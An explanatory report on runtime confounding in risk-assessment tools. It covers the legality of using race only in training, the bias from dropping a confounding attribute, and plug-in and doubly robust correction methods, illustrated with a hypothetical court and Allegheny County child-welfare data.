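In the EU, Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, which plausibly includes fitting a model with ethnicity to remove a distortion that past decisions introduced. But the developer would need to show that other data would not suffice, and that the bias was likely to cause prohibited discrimination, infringe fundamental rights or endanger health or safety. Evidence that ethnicity made the scores slightly more accurate would probably not be enough. Using sex or age does not require this exception, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply.

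### The dispute over training-only use

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie challenge the view that any use of race is unconstitutional. They propose two methods that use race during training to remove the influence it would otherwise have through the other inputs. The finished tool gives two people with the same allowed inputs the same score, whatever their race. They argue that this upholds equal protection because nobody's treatment depends on whether they belong to a protected group. They reject the strictest alternative, excluding race and everything correlated with it, because that would rule out nearly every input.

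Prince and Schwarcz are sympathetic to the aim, and their list of promising remedies includes models that isolate the predictive power of inputs other than the protected trait. But they recognise the objection that the process itself discriminates by group to prevent discrimination.

Part of the disagreement is about when the relevant treatment takes place. The finished tool doesn't use a defendant's race, so changing the defendant's race alone would not change the score. But the developers used the race of every person in the historical data to set the weights. Some new defendants will get a higher score than they would have if the developers had ignored race, and a judge may detain them as a result. Using race only in training looks acceptable if equal protection governs only how the state applies a rule to individuals, but it needs a justification if equal protection also governs how the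 state writes the rule.

The developers' reason for using race would then matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. That was an employment case, but it suggests a legal risk for an agency that builds several models and picks one because using it would lead to fewer Black defendants being detained. Another agency might keep race in training because race influenced past release decisions and distorted the records. It would be trying to estimate correctly the average outcome among all defendants with the same allowed inputs, and it would have the same reason to do so whichever group's scores went up.

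The second agency is in a stronger position. The CFPB objects that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance results by race, but correcting a confounder involves no target for any group. Yang and Dobbie's proposed methods go further because they are designed to remove race's influence through the other inputs. A challenger could more easily portray that as an attempt to change racial outcomes, even though the tool applies the same formula to everyone.

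A court that applied strict scrutiny would also ask whether the agency could have achieved its aim without using race. The agency would need evidence that deleting race from training caused a substantial error and that other recorded information could not correct it. Yang and Dobbie wrote three years before *Students for Fair Admissions*, and a court may now be less receptive to their argument.

### The case for leaving the attribute out altogether

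Many people object to using race against an individual even when it improves a prediction. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, quoted by Yang and Dobbie, argue that in employment, considering membership of a protected class is a "classificatory harm in itself". On this view, sorting people by race is wrong even if it makes predictions more accurate. Using race only in training answers part of this objection, because the tool does not sort new cases by race. People who believe the state should not use race at all to make its rules would still object.

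Laws against discrimination also have aims that accurate prediction can defeat. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several, including sharing risk across society, countering stereotypes, and not deterring people from doing something valuable. For instance, people may avoid a useful genetic test if they fear an insurer will learn the result. A promise that insurers will never see the result is easier to believe than a promise that they will use it only to fit their models.

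An agency that holds race data for training could also misuse it later, by adding race to the live inputs or letting staff see it when they make decisions. Outsiders would find this hard to detect from the scores, but they can check much more easily that a dataset has no race column. Strict access rules reduce the risk only if someone enforces them.

People in the historical records also have privacy grounds to object. Their sensitive data would improve the scores of later applicants or defendants, while they themselves would bear the risk of a leak and might gain nothing. The objection is stronger where an organisation would have to start collecting the attribute than where it already holds the data for another lawful purpose.

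Some members of the public also prefer exclusion. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training examined a model that used 20 features to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The researchers explained how the model worked and how much weight it gave each feature, then helped the participants turn their ideas of fairness into measurable criteria. Nine participants said the model should not use certain features at all. One of them asked why anyone would collect gender or foreign worker status "because we're going to exclude them anyway", but accepted that there might be statistical reasons to have the data afterwards.

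The group produced 47 criteria, of which ten, from nine people, required the developers to exclude specified features from training. Some of these also covered features that are not protected attributes. For example, one participant wanted to exclude whether the applicant had a telephone, along with gender and foreign worker status. Eight participants would instead allow sensitive features in training as long as they had little or no weight in the predictions.

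The study was small, recruited participants through a university's public postings and social media, and covered only credit. Some participants wanted the attribute excluded from training when they thought about fairness for themselves. The study doesn't show how common that view is, or whether those participants would keep it after learning that exclusion can make the scores less accurate or less fair.

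The more permissive answers do not necessarily support training-only use either. One participant's criterion allowed gender and age in the model but required their weights to be zero. Fixing a weight at zero while fitting a regression produces the same model as deleting the feature. To correct for gender's influence on past decisions, developers have to let gender take whatever weight fits the data, and only afterwards prevent it from affecting anyone's score.

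## Dropping the attribute from training: how large the error is and which way it runs

Developers who are not allowed to score people by race usually delete race before they train the model. They take past cases that received the decision under study and predict the recorded outcomes from the allowed inputs V alone, a method Coston and colleagues call treatment-conditional regression. For a pretrial tool, this means using the records of released defendants to estimate how often people with a given criminal history miss a hearing. If race is a confounder, the method estimates the wrong quantity, no matter how many records the developers collect.

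### Deriving the error

With unlimited data, treatment-conditional regression would give each case the score

ω(v) = E[Y | A = a, V = v],

which is the average recorded outcome among cases with inputs v that received decision a. The target, ν(v), is the average potential outcome among all cases with those inputs.

If the three assumptions introduced earlier hold, both quantities are averages of μ(v, z), the average potential outcome for each combination of allowed inputs and excluded attributes. They differ only in how they weight the groups:

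ω(v) = Σ μ(v, z) P(z | v, A = a)

ν(v) = Σ μ(v, z) P(z | v)

The sums run over the values of z. In ω(v), each group counts in proportion to its share of the cases that received the decision. In ν(v), it counts in proportion to its share of all cases. Subtracting one from the other gives what Coston and colleagues call the confounding bias:

b(v) = ω(v) − ν(v) = Σ μ(v, z) [P(z | v, A = a) − P(z | v)]

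A second form makes the size and sign easier to see. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of the released defendants equals its share of all defendants, multiplied by its own release rate and divided by the overall release rate. With two groups, the bias is therefore

b(v) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(π₁ − π₀) / π̄,

where q is group 1's share of all cases with inputs v, μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' risks if released, π₁ and π₀ are their propensities, and π̄ is the overall release rate. The bias is negative if judges released the riskier group less often, and positive if they released it more often.

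### A worked example

A hypothetical court has records of 2,000 past defendants. Its tool may use only one input, whether the defendant has a prior record. The excluded attribute is whether the defendant belongs to group 1 or group 0. The outcome is harm after release, such as a missed hearing, and the court records it accurately.

| Prior record | Group | Defendants | Release rate | Released | Risk of harm if released | Released defendants who caused harm |
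|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 600 | 25% | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Yes | 0 | 400 | 75% | 300 | 30% | 90 |
| No | 1 | 200 | 50% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| No | 0 | 800 | 90% | 720 | 10% | 72 |

Of the 450 released defendants with a record, 165 (36.7%) caused harm. Of the 820 without a record, 102 (12.4%) did. A tool trained without the group column would use these two rates as its scores.

If judges had released everybody, 420 of the 1,000 defendants with a record and 140 of the 1,000 without one would have caused harm, so the correct scores are 42% and 14%. The tool's scores are too low because group 1 makes up 60% of all defendants with a record but only a third of those judges released. A court that released everyone the tool scored below 40% would release all the defendants with a record, although their average risk is 42%.

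Now suppose judges had favoured group 1 instead, releasing 75% of its members with a record and 90% of those without, compared with 25% and 50% in group 0. The risks stay the same, but the training data now contain too many people from the riskier group, so the tool's scores are too high.

| Prior record | Correct score | Score if judges released group 1 less often | Score if judges released group 1 more often |
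|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.420 | 0.367 | 0.464 |
| No | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.162 |

The tool gives both groups the same score for the same record, but the error affects group 1 more because its members are more likely to have a record. Under the original pattern, dropping the attribute lowers the average score by 4.4 percentage points in group 1 and 2.8 in group 0. Under the reversed pattern, it raises the average by 3.8 points in group 1 and 2.9 in group 0.

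Dropping the attribute can therefore benefit the group that past judges treated more harshly, at least if a low score leads to release. The same understatement of risk would hurt people who need a high score to get help, as in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Which way the error usually runs

Coston and colleagues expect treatment-conditional regression to understate risk in the common situation where the tool predicts what will happen without intervention and past officials intervened more often in more dangerous cases.

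Their proof starts with cases that have the same allowed inputs. Some would turn out badly without intervention (Y^0 = 1) and others would turn out well (Y^0 = 0). If officials were better than chance at telling them apart, they left the bad cases alone less often:

P(A = 0 | V, Y^0 = 1) < P(A = 0 | V, Y^0 = 0)

The overall rate at which officials left cases alone lies between these two rates, so they left the good cases alone more often than average. By Bayes' rule, good cases are then overrepresented among those without intervention, and

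E[Y^0 | V, A = 0] < E[Y^0 | V].

The better past officials were at recognising danger from information outside V, the more a tool trained without that information will understate the danger. A new official who trusts the low scores may dismiss cases that earlier officials would have caught.

Prejudice in past decisions could push the error either way. If judges detained one group more often, and its members were more likely to miss hearings than other defendants with the same inputs, the released defendants will be less risky than average and the tool will understate risk. If the group's members were less likely to miss hearings, the released defendants will be riskier than average and the tool will overstate risk.

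The usual direction of the error also reverses when the tool predicts the risk if the agency intervenes. Allegheny County's tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home after an investigation, using records of families that screeners chose to investigate. If screeners chose the families in greater danger from among those with the same inputs, the records overstate the average risk for families with those inputs.

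This can happen even when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a loan officer approved the applicants who seemed most reliable in interviews, and the developers then left the interview notes out of training. The approved applicants would repay more often than the average applicant with the same credit history, even if getting the loan did nothing to make them more reliable.

### When the error is small

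The bias is zero if, among cases with the same allowed inputs, the groups received the decision at the same rate or faced the same risk. With three or more groups, it can also be zero by coincidence. Suppose three equal-sized groups have risks of 20%, 40% and 20%, and judges released 40%, 60% and 80% of them. The released defendants have an average risk of 26.7%, the same as all defendants. Developers could not count on this happening for every combination of inputs.

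The same gap in release rates causes a larger error when few people are released. In the example, judges released 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 among defendants with a record, and the tool's score was 5.3 points too low. Release rates of 5% and 15% would produce the same error, because group 0 would still be three times as likely to be released. Rates of 85% and 95%, also ten points apart, would produce an error of only half a point. A lender that approved few applicants therefore has more reason to worry about a ten-point gap than a court that released nearly everyone.

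The error also shrinks if the allowed inputs predict the attribute well, because cases with the same inputs then mostly belong to one group. Coston and colleagues ran simulations in which both allowed and excluded features raised risk and lowered the chance of receiving the decision. The error fell as the two kinds of feature became more correlated. A tool with many inputs that correlate with race may therefore have little confounding bias, although race can still influence its scores through those inputs, which is a separate problem.

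Limited data also causes error, in addition to confounding. Coston and colleagues show that the expected squared error of treatment-conditional regression is at most twice the sum of b(v)² and the error from estimating ω(v) with limited data. More training cases reduce the estimation error but leave b(v) unchanged. In the example, a million training cases would only bring the tool's score for defendants with a record closer to 36.7%.

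Treatment-conditional regression, the simpler method, can still be the better choice when data are limited or confounding is weak. The researchers simulated data with 500 features and varied the number of confounders that the finished model could not use. With LASSO regression, treatment-conditional regression did well when there were few of these confounders but got worse as their number increased. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, errors were much larger, and treatment-conditional regression was the most accurate method when confounding was weak.

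In another simulation with 3,000 cases, 400 allowed features and 20 confounders, dropping the confounders from training gave a mean squared error of 16.64 under LASSO, compared with 11.10 for the best method that kept them in. These figures depend on how the researchers designed the data, so they don't indicate how much a real agency would gain.

### Why guessing the attribute does not help

Developers might try to get round the restriction by guessing each person's group from the allowed inputs. Coston and colleagues point out that this leaves the bias in place. A guess computed from V contains no information beyond V, so adding it to the model changes nothing:

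E[Y | A = a, V = v, f(v)] = ω(v),

where f(v) is the guess.

Training with the real group data and then scoring each new person as a member of their most likely group would also give wrong scores. In the example, most defendants with a record belong to group 1, so all of them would get that group's score of 50%. Most defendants without a record belong to group 0, so all of them would get 10%. The correct scores are 42% and 14%, so both errors are larger than those from dropping the attribute.

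The developers should instead average the two groups' risks, weighting each group by its share of all defendants with the same inputs. This gives exactly 42% and 14% without guessing about any individual, and the methods in the next section are based on the same idea.

Developers could better guess a person's group by using information outside the allowed inputs, such as a surname. But the tool would then be using a substitute for race to score people, which the restriction was meant to prevent.

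### Tests of deleting the attribute

Researchers who test deletion on real data usually want to know whether it reduces gaps in error rates between groups. Such gaps can exist even when b(v) is zero, so these tests do not measure confounding bias. They are relevant, however, to the popular belief that a model without the protected attribute will treat groups equally.

Dropping the attribute may have mixed results. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, give the example of a hiring model that uses college grades. First-generation college students may get lower grades than classmates with the same potential. A model that includes first-generation status can adjust for this, so deleting the attribute may hurt them. But the model may also learn to mark these students down if past obstacles made them less likely to succeed in their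 first job. Deleting the attribute removes that direct penalty, but the model may still penalize them through other inputs, such as school district.

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested deleting the protected attribute in four settings, each with between 4,593 and 801,242 people, buildings or projects. They trained many kinds of model on earlier records and tested them on later ones. In each setting, an organisation could help or inspect only a fixed number of cases, such as the 500 people at highest risk of going to jail. They compared true positive rates between groups because the main concern was that people who needed help would miss out.

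| Setting | What the model predicted | Attribute removed | Effect on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | Race | Somewhat larger |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Housing violation within a year | Median income | No change |
| School support, El Salvador | Student not returning the next year | Age relative to grade | Somewhat smaller |
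| School crowdfunding, DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | Poverty level | Somewhat smaller |

The original models had gaps of 30% to 100%, and deletion did not eliminate the gap in any of the four settings. In El Salvador, the improvement also came with a moderate loss of precision, meaning that a smaller share of the students the model selected went on to drop out.

Only the Kansas test removed race, so the study offers little evidence about race. Lamba and colleagues also checked predictions against recorded outcomes, and some of those records depend on past decisions. San Jose, for example, finds violations by inspecting buildings but cannot inspect every unit every year. A model could match the inspection records well and still be wrong about buildings that inspectors tended to skip.

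In *Fairway*, Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) removed sex, race or age from the training and test data of five public datasets popular in fairness research, then fitted logistic regressions. The datasets covered income, reoffending, two kinds of credit risk and heart disease, and ranged from 297 to 48,842 people. Gaps between groups in true and false positive rates hardly changed, although the paper gives no figures for this test.

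The researchers had expected correlated inputs to explain the result, but after checking the correlations they blamed biased labels. They argued that the data recorded unfair past judgements, made by people or algorithms, as outcomes. This explanation is doubtful for some of the datasets. The income data record whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which is not a judgement about that person, even if discrimination affected their pay.

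Correlated inputs are also hard to rule out. A model without the sex column can give men and women different average scores only if their other inputs differ. Inputs that are each only weakly related to sex may together predict it well. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* found that, on New York City pretrial data, tools that excluded race still reflected it through correlated inputs.

### Allegheny County's decision to omit race

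Allegheny County's developers compared versions of their first tool with and without race before leaving race out. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports the results. The developers sorted referrals into four risk groups, from "low" to a top group that screeners had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the requirement.

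| Measure | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the top group placed outside the home within two years | 22.3% | 22.6% |
| Children in the low group placed outside the home within two years | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Black children's share of the top group | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| Black children's share of the low group | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| Abuse-related deaths and near-deaths in the top group | 49% | 49% |

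Including race made the tool slightly better at separating high-risk from low-risk children. The placement rate in the top group was 14.05 times the rate in the low group with race, and 12.28 times without it. But including race also increased the concentration of Black children in the top group. The developers recommended omitting race because both versions put the same share of deaths and near-deaths in that group. They also advised the county to keep monitoring racial disparities.

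The Allegheny County Department of Human Services simplified the result when it said that race did not improve accuracy. The developers had found a small improvement and decided that it did not justify the drawbacks of including race.

The figures for deaths and near-deaths are weak evidence that race added nothing. They cover only 123 cases, including some in which the child had died or nearly died before or around the time of the referral. Only 18 referrals came more than 50 days before the incident.

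If race did not help predict placement among investigated children with the same inputs, it could not confound the estimate of placement risk after an investigation. A small gain in accuracy from including race therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that dropping it caused little bias.

In the invented court, dropping the group column makes the score for defendants with a record 5.3 points too low. Yet adding the column would reduce the mean squared error among released defendants by only about 4%, from 0.153 to 0.147, which a developer might reasonably call negligible. Checking the score against released defendants would not reveal the error, because 36.7% of those with a record caused harm, exactly matching the score.

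To estimate the bias, the county would also need to know how much race affected past screening decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool, provide some of this evidence in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They studied referrals made between 2010 and 2020, mostly for alleged neglect, and left out those the county was legally required to investigate. They also calculated the risk scores that earlier referrals would have received.

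Before the county introduced the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap was 6 points among referrals with the same risk score, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. So past decisions probably depended on race, or on unrecorded facts related to race, even among similar families.

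About half of the referrals involved a Black child, and in the developers' data screeners investigated 47% of all referrals. If the placement rate among investigated families with the same inputs differed by 5 points between Black and white children, then with a 6-point gap in investigation rates, dropping race would shift the estimated risk by only about 0.16 points, on a rough calculation. A 5-point difference would be large, since about 10% of all referred children were placed within two years. The error could be larger for particular kinds of family, because the 6-point gap is an average and families with the same score can have different inputs.

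The tool has since reduced this source of bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap among referrals with the same score shrank by 3.1 points after the county introduced the tool. If the county trains a new model on more recent records, dropping race should matter less than before, unless other things have changed.

Coston and colleagues tested treatment-conditional regression on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. They predicted whether the county would offer services to a family if it investigated, and treated race and the allegations made in the call as the excluded attributes. Dropping both from training gave a mean squared error of 0.290, compared with 0.249 for a method that used them only in training. The difference was statistically significant, but neither model predicted well, since giving every family a score of 50% would produce an error of 0.25.

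If both models had estimated their targets perfectly, the difference of 0.041 would equal the average of b(v)², which implies a typical bias of about 20 percentage points. Race alone could hardly produce a bias that large, because even if every Black family would have been offered services and no white family would, a 6-point gap in investigation rates would shift the average by only about 3 points. The allegations probably account for much more of the difference than race does.

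## Training with the attribute and predicting without it

In the invented court, a developer can get correct scores by averaging the two groups' risks in the right proportions. With one input and two groups, this takes a minute by hand. A real tool may have hundreds of inputs, so few people in the records share the same values, and developers need regression models to do the averaging. Coston and colleagues give two methods for this. Both use the excluded attributes Z to build the tool, but the finished formula takes only the allowed inputs V.

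### The plug-in method

Both methods rely on an identity that holds under consistency, training ignorability and positivity:

ν(v) = E[μ(V, Z) | V = v]

To get the correct score for inputs v, one takes everyone with those inputs, works out the expected potential outcome for each person from V and Z together, and averages the results. The plug-in method does this in three steps:

1. Among past cases that received the decision under study, fit a model of the recorded outcome on V and Z. Its predictions are μ̂(V, Z).
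2. Use this model to calculate a prediction for every past case, including those that received a different decision.
3. Fit a second model that predicts these values from V alone. This second model is the finished tool.

In the court, the first step uses data on released defendants. Among those with a record, 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 caused harm. The second step scores everyone with a record, assigning 50% to all 600 members of group 1, including the 450 whom judges detained, and 30% to all 400 members of group 0. The average across these 1,000 defendants is 42%, which is the correct score.

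Developers must include the detained defendants in the last step. If they ran it only on released defendants, group 1 would again make up a third of the people with a record instead of 60%, and the score would fall back to 36.7%.

One reviewer of the paper by Coston and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, expected the plug-in method to be in wide use already. The reviewer called treatment-conditional regression a "straw-man baseline" because they had never heard of analysts discarding known confounders that would be unavailable later. But Allegheny County's developers chose between a model with race and a model without it, so the baseline is realistic for at least one prominent tool.

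### The doubly robust method

The plug-in method relies entirely on the outcome model, so if that model is wrong about the people judges detained, the tool will be wrong too. The doubly robust method adds a propensity model to correct some of these mistakes.

Developers fit the outcome model as before. They also use all past cases to fit a model of the chance that a case with given V and Z received the decision, π̂(V, Z). They then calculate a pseudo-outcome for each case, a number that takes the place of the potential outcome in the final regression:

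φ = μ̂(V, Z) + (1[A = a] / π̂(V, Z)) × (Y − μ̂(V, Z))

The term 1[A = a] is 1 if the case received the decision under study and 0 otherwise. Finally, the developers regress φ on V.

For a detained defendant, the pseudo-outcome is the outcome model's prediction. For a released defendant, the formula adds the model's error for that person, divided by the propensity. Judges released a quarter of the group 1 defendants with a record, so each one they released represents four people and the error counts four times.

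The table shows the calculation for the 1,000 defendants with a record, using the correct risks (0.5 and 0.3) and release rates (0.25 and 0.75).

| Group | What happened | Defendants | Pseudo-outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released, caused harm | 75 | 0.5 + 0.5/0.25 = 2.5 | 187.5 |
| 1 | Released, no harm | 75 | 0.5 − 0.5/0.25 = −1.5 | −112.5 |
| 1 | Detained | 450 | 0.5 | 225 |
| 0 | Released, caused harm | 90 | 0.3 + 0.7/0.75 = 1.233 | 111 |
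| 0 | Released, no harm | 210 | 0.3 − 0.3/0.75 = −0.1 | −21 |
| 0 | Detained | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

The totals add up to 420, so the average is 0.42. Values such as 2.5 and −1.5 make no sense as one person's risk, but only the averages matter.

The corrections cancel out here because the outcome model is right. They become useful when it is wrong. Suppose the outcome model ignores the groups and predicts 40% for everyone with a record, or the propensity model ignores them and uses the overall release rate of 45%. The two methods then give these scores:

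| Outcome model | Propensity model | Plug-in score | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 42% | 42% |
| Correct | Ignores the groups | 42% | 42% |
| Ignores the groups | Correct | 40% | 42% |
| Ignores the groups | 30% instead of 25% for group 1 | 40% | 41% |
| Ignores the groups | Ignores the groups | 40% | 36.7% |

The doubly robust score is correct if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. If the outcome model is wrong and the propensity model is slightly wrong, part of the outcome model's error remains. If each model leaves out group membership, the score is 36.7%, the same as if developers had deleted the attribute. In this example, that is further from the truth than the plug-in score.

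### Why each stage needs separate records

A flexible model fits chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones. If developers use the same records to fit the outcome model and to calculate the pseudo-outcomes, the errors Y − μ̂ will be smaller than they would be for new people. In the extreme case, the model reproduces every recorded outcome, so the errors on those records and the doubly robust correction are both zero.

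Developers can avoid this by splitting the records. For the plug-in method, Coston and colleagues fit the outcome model on one half and the final model on the other. For the doubly robust method, they use one third for the outcome model, one for the propensity model and one for the final regression. The developers then rotate the roles so that every record is used in every stage, and average the resulting models. Statisticians call this cross-fitting.

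Splitting the data also has a theoretical justification. Guarantees about a regression's accuracy usually assume that its training cases are independent. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek (2023), in *Orthogonal prediction of counterfactual outcomes*, point out that pseudo-outcomes break this assumption if they come from models fitted on the same cases. Their version of cross-fitting uses the data more fully by dividing the records into five parts, calculating the pseudo-outcomes for each part from models trained on the other four, and then fitting one final model on all five.

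Related cases should stay in the same part of the data. Coston and colleagues kept siblings together when they split the Allegheny data into training and test sets, because siblings share much of their family history and often appear in the same call.

### How the errors compare in theory

Coston and colleagues compare both methods with an imaginary "oracle" that has the potential outcome of every past case, including how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and regresses it on V. Even the oracle makes some error, because the number of cases is limited. Apart from constant factors, the expected squared errors have these upper bounds:

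- **Plug-in:** the oracle's error, plus the error of the outcome model.
- **Doubly robust:** the oracle's error, plus the error of the outcome model multiplied by the error of the propensity model.

If both models have a mean squared error of 0.04, their predictions are typically off by about 20 percentage points. The outcome model's error adds 0.04 to the plug-in bound, but the product of the two models' errors adds only 0.0016 to the doubly robust bound. The product also shrinks faster as data accumulate. If each model's squared error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of cases, 10,000 cases would give terms of about 0.01 and 0.0001. These figures leave out constant factors, which are larger when some propensities are close to zero.

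The bounds assume that each stage uses separate records and that the final regression is stable. Methods that average over nearby cases meet the stability condition, but linear regression may not. Coston and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough to bound linear regression's average error.

The plug-in method has to learn how the outcome depends on V and Z together, even though the finished score depends on V alone. If Z is the full text of a hotline call, learning from both is much harder than learning from V alone, and in theory the doubly robust method, with its extra model, should do better. If Z adds little to V, the two methods should perform about equally. This is the case for a tool with hundreds of inputs that excludes only race, so its developers have little theoretical reason to expect a large gain from the more complicated method.

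### Simulations, including some that favoured the common practice

The actual errors can be smaller than their upper bounds, so Coston and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data for which they knew the correct scores. One test was the LASSO simulation with 20 confounders from the last section. They then repeated it with a final model that was too simple, because the correct score now depended on the squares of some inputs and the model could use only the unsquared values.

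| Method | Mean squared error | Mean squared error with a final model that was too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 16.64 | 35.52 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 |

The doubly robust method's error was a third lower than that of the common practice when the final model was adequate, and 12% lower when it was too simple. Oversimplifying the final model added about 20 to the doubly robust method's error, more than three times the reduction from choosing that method over the common practice. The researchers did not split the data in these simulations because they expected some practitioners to be reluctant to split it. The simulations therefore did not meet the conditions of the theory, though the results agree with it.

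In a related simulation, all three methods made their largest errors where the true risk was highest, and those are the cases a child welfare agency would most want scored accurately. Treatment-conditional regression underestimated risk at every level of predicted risk, while the plug-in and doubly robust methods underestimated it only at the higher levels.

With random forests, the common practice performed best when confounding was weak, and also when the tool had few allowed inputs, even with 20 confounders missing. It performed about as well as the doubly robust method when confounding was strong. The large errors of random forests affected the common practice least because it uses only one model, while the plug-in method uses two and the doubly robust method uses three.

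The NeurIPS reviewer who objected to the baseline asked whether this was an effect of sample size. With more data, the extra error from the additional models should shrink while the confounding bias stays the same. Most of the simulations used 1,000 training cases, and the paper reports no test of whether increasing that number changes the result.

Vansteelandt and Morzywołek show how much the error depends on the first-stage models. They simulated 20 variables, four of which affected both treatment and outcome. In one version, the finished model could use five variables, including all four of these confounders. A model fitted to treated cases alone had a mean squared error of 105. They also tested a variant of the plug-in method that keeps the recorded outcome for treated cases and fills in a prediction for the rest. Its error was 128 with predictions from random forests, so the extra stage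 made the result worse. With predictions from an ensemble of several kinds of model, its error fell to 39. The same change reduced the doubly robust method's error from 102 to 43.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the ranking changed again. The plug-in variant had errors of 0.011 to 0.014, compared with 0.020 to 0.022 for the model fitted to treated cases alone. The doubly robust method did slightly better than the treated-only model with random forests, but much worse with the ensemble, with errors of 0.032 to 0.037. Developers therefore cannot choose a method from theory alone, and a more flexible first stage does not always help.

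### The test on Allegheny County's hotline calls

In the test introduced in the last section, Coston and colleagues predicted offers of services, with race and the call's allegations as the excluded attributes. The data covered more than 30,000 calls about over 70,000 children, with more than 1,000 features per call. They used random forests for the first stage and LASSO regression for the second, so that the final model would be easy to interpret.

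| Method | Estimated mean squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 0.290 | 0.287 to 0.293 |
| Plug-in | 0.249 | 0.246 to 0.251 |
| Doubly robust | 0.248 | 0.245 to 0.250 |

Both methods that used the excluded information in training clearly beat the one that did not. The difference between those two is too small to matter. This fits the theory, because race and the allegations were a small part of a very large set of features. The researchers could not observe what would have happened to families that screeners did not investigate, so they estimated the errors with a formula that relies on the same assumptions as the methods. If screeners acted on something the county did not record, the error estimates could be wrong as well.

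The test cannot settle whether an agency should use race in training. The researchers adjusted for race and the allegations together, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from race. To find out, they would need another model that used the allegations in training but left race out entirely. Race's contribution would be the difference between that model and the full plug-in model. An agency defending its use of race under strict scrutiny would want this comparison.

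The choice of outcome also limits how far the result supports Coston and colleagues' suggestion that the two methods could help workers identify children at risk. The label "services offered" is open to the bias discussed earlier, so a model can predict it well and still miss children in danger.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate the screeners, using all the recorded information, including race and the allegations. Its error in predicting services was 0.321, the highest of any model. Screeners' past decisions to investigate were evidently a poor guide to which families would be offered services.

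### What a correct average leaves out

Using the attribute in training corrects the average score, but the tool still scores people without the information the attribute provides. Everyone with a record in the court gets a score of 42%, although the risk is 50% in one group and 30% in the other.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues separate these two losses for decisions made in sequence, such as a course of treatment that doctors adjust over time. In one experiment, which used a simulator of Alzheimer's patients, they withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers from the finished treatment rule. Rules trained with these variables did about as well as rules trained without them, so correcting for them in training made little difference. Letting the rule use the disease subtype when choosing a treatment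 improved its results substantially, while the other five variables added nothing detectable. In a separate simulation with stronger confounding, rules trained without the withheld variables performed worse, and the estimates of their performance were unreliable.

The purpose of restricting a protected attribute is to give up that information at scoring time. An agency could still use this kind of comparison to learn how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

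An ethics reviewer for NeurIPS raised a more basic objection and opposed accepting the paper by Coston and colleagues. An early version of the paper used parole as an example, and the reviewer argued that if parole boards had used race unfairly, the method would satisfy the law without resolving the unfairness. The area chair accepted the paper anyway, partly because runtime confounding also arises where fairness is not at issue.

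The reviewer is right about the method's scope. The method estimates how cases would turn out under a given decision and corrects only for who received that decision in the past. The 42% score is high partly because most defendants with a record in this court belong to the riskier group. A developer who considers that unfair has to change the target, because a more accurate estimate of the same target will still reflect the group's higher risk.

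### Prediction intervals

A risk score is an average, and individual cases can turn out very differently. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain a new case's potential outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Intervals are most useful for outcomes on a scale, such as days in hospital. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a missed hearing, the interval could only be "yes", "no" or both, which adds little to a probability.

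The researchers build on conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on past cases to set the width of the interval. Suppose a model predicts how long stroke patients will stay in hospital after a certain operation, and it was wrong by no more than three days for 90% of comparable patients. Its prediction plus or minus three days is then a 90% interval.

Runtime confounding makes it hard to find comparable patients. The hospital can calculate the model's errors only for patients who had the operation, and doctors may have chosen them partly based on information that the finished model cannot use, such as blood flow in the brain. Barnatchez and colleagues therefore weight each patient's error by one over the propensity, which they calculate from V and Z. A second weight adjusts for differences in V between the training population and the population the model will serve.

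This weighted method alone produces valid intervals if the weights are accurate. The researchers' main proposal also models how likely the errors are to fall below a given cut-off. The remaining inaccuracy then depends on products of estimation errors, as with the doubly robust method.

The intervals require the usual three assumptions and two more about the new population:

- **Source exchangeability:** among cases with the same allowed inputs, the potential outcome is unrelated to whether the case belongs to the training population or the new one.
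- **Source positivity:** every kind of case in the new population, as described by V, had some chance of appearing in the training population.

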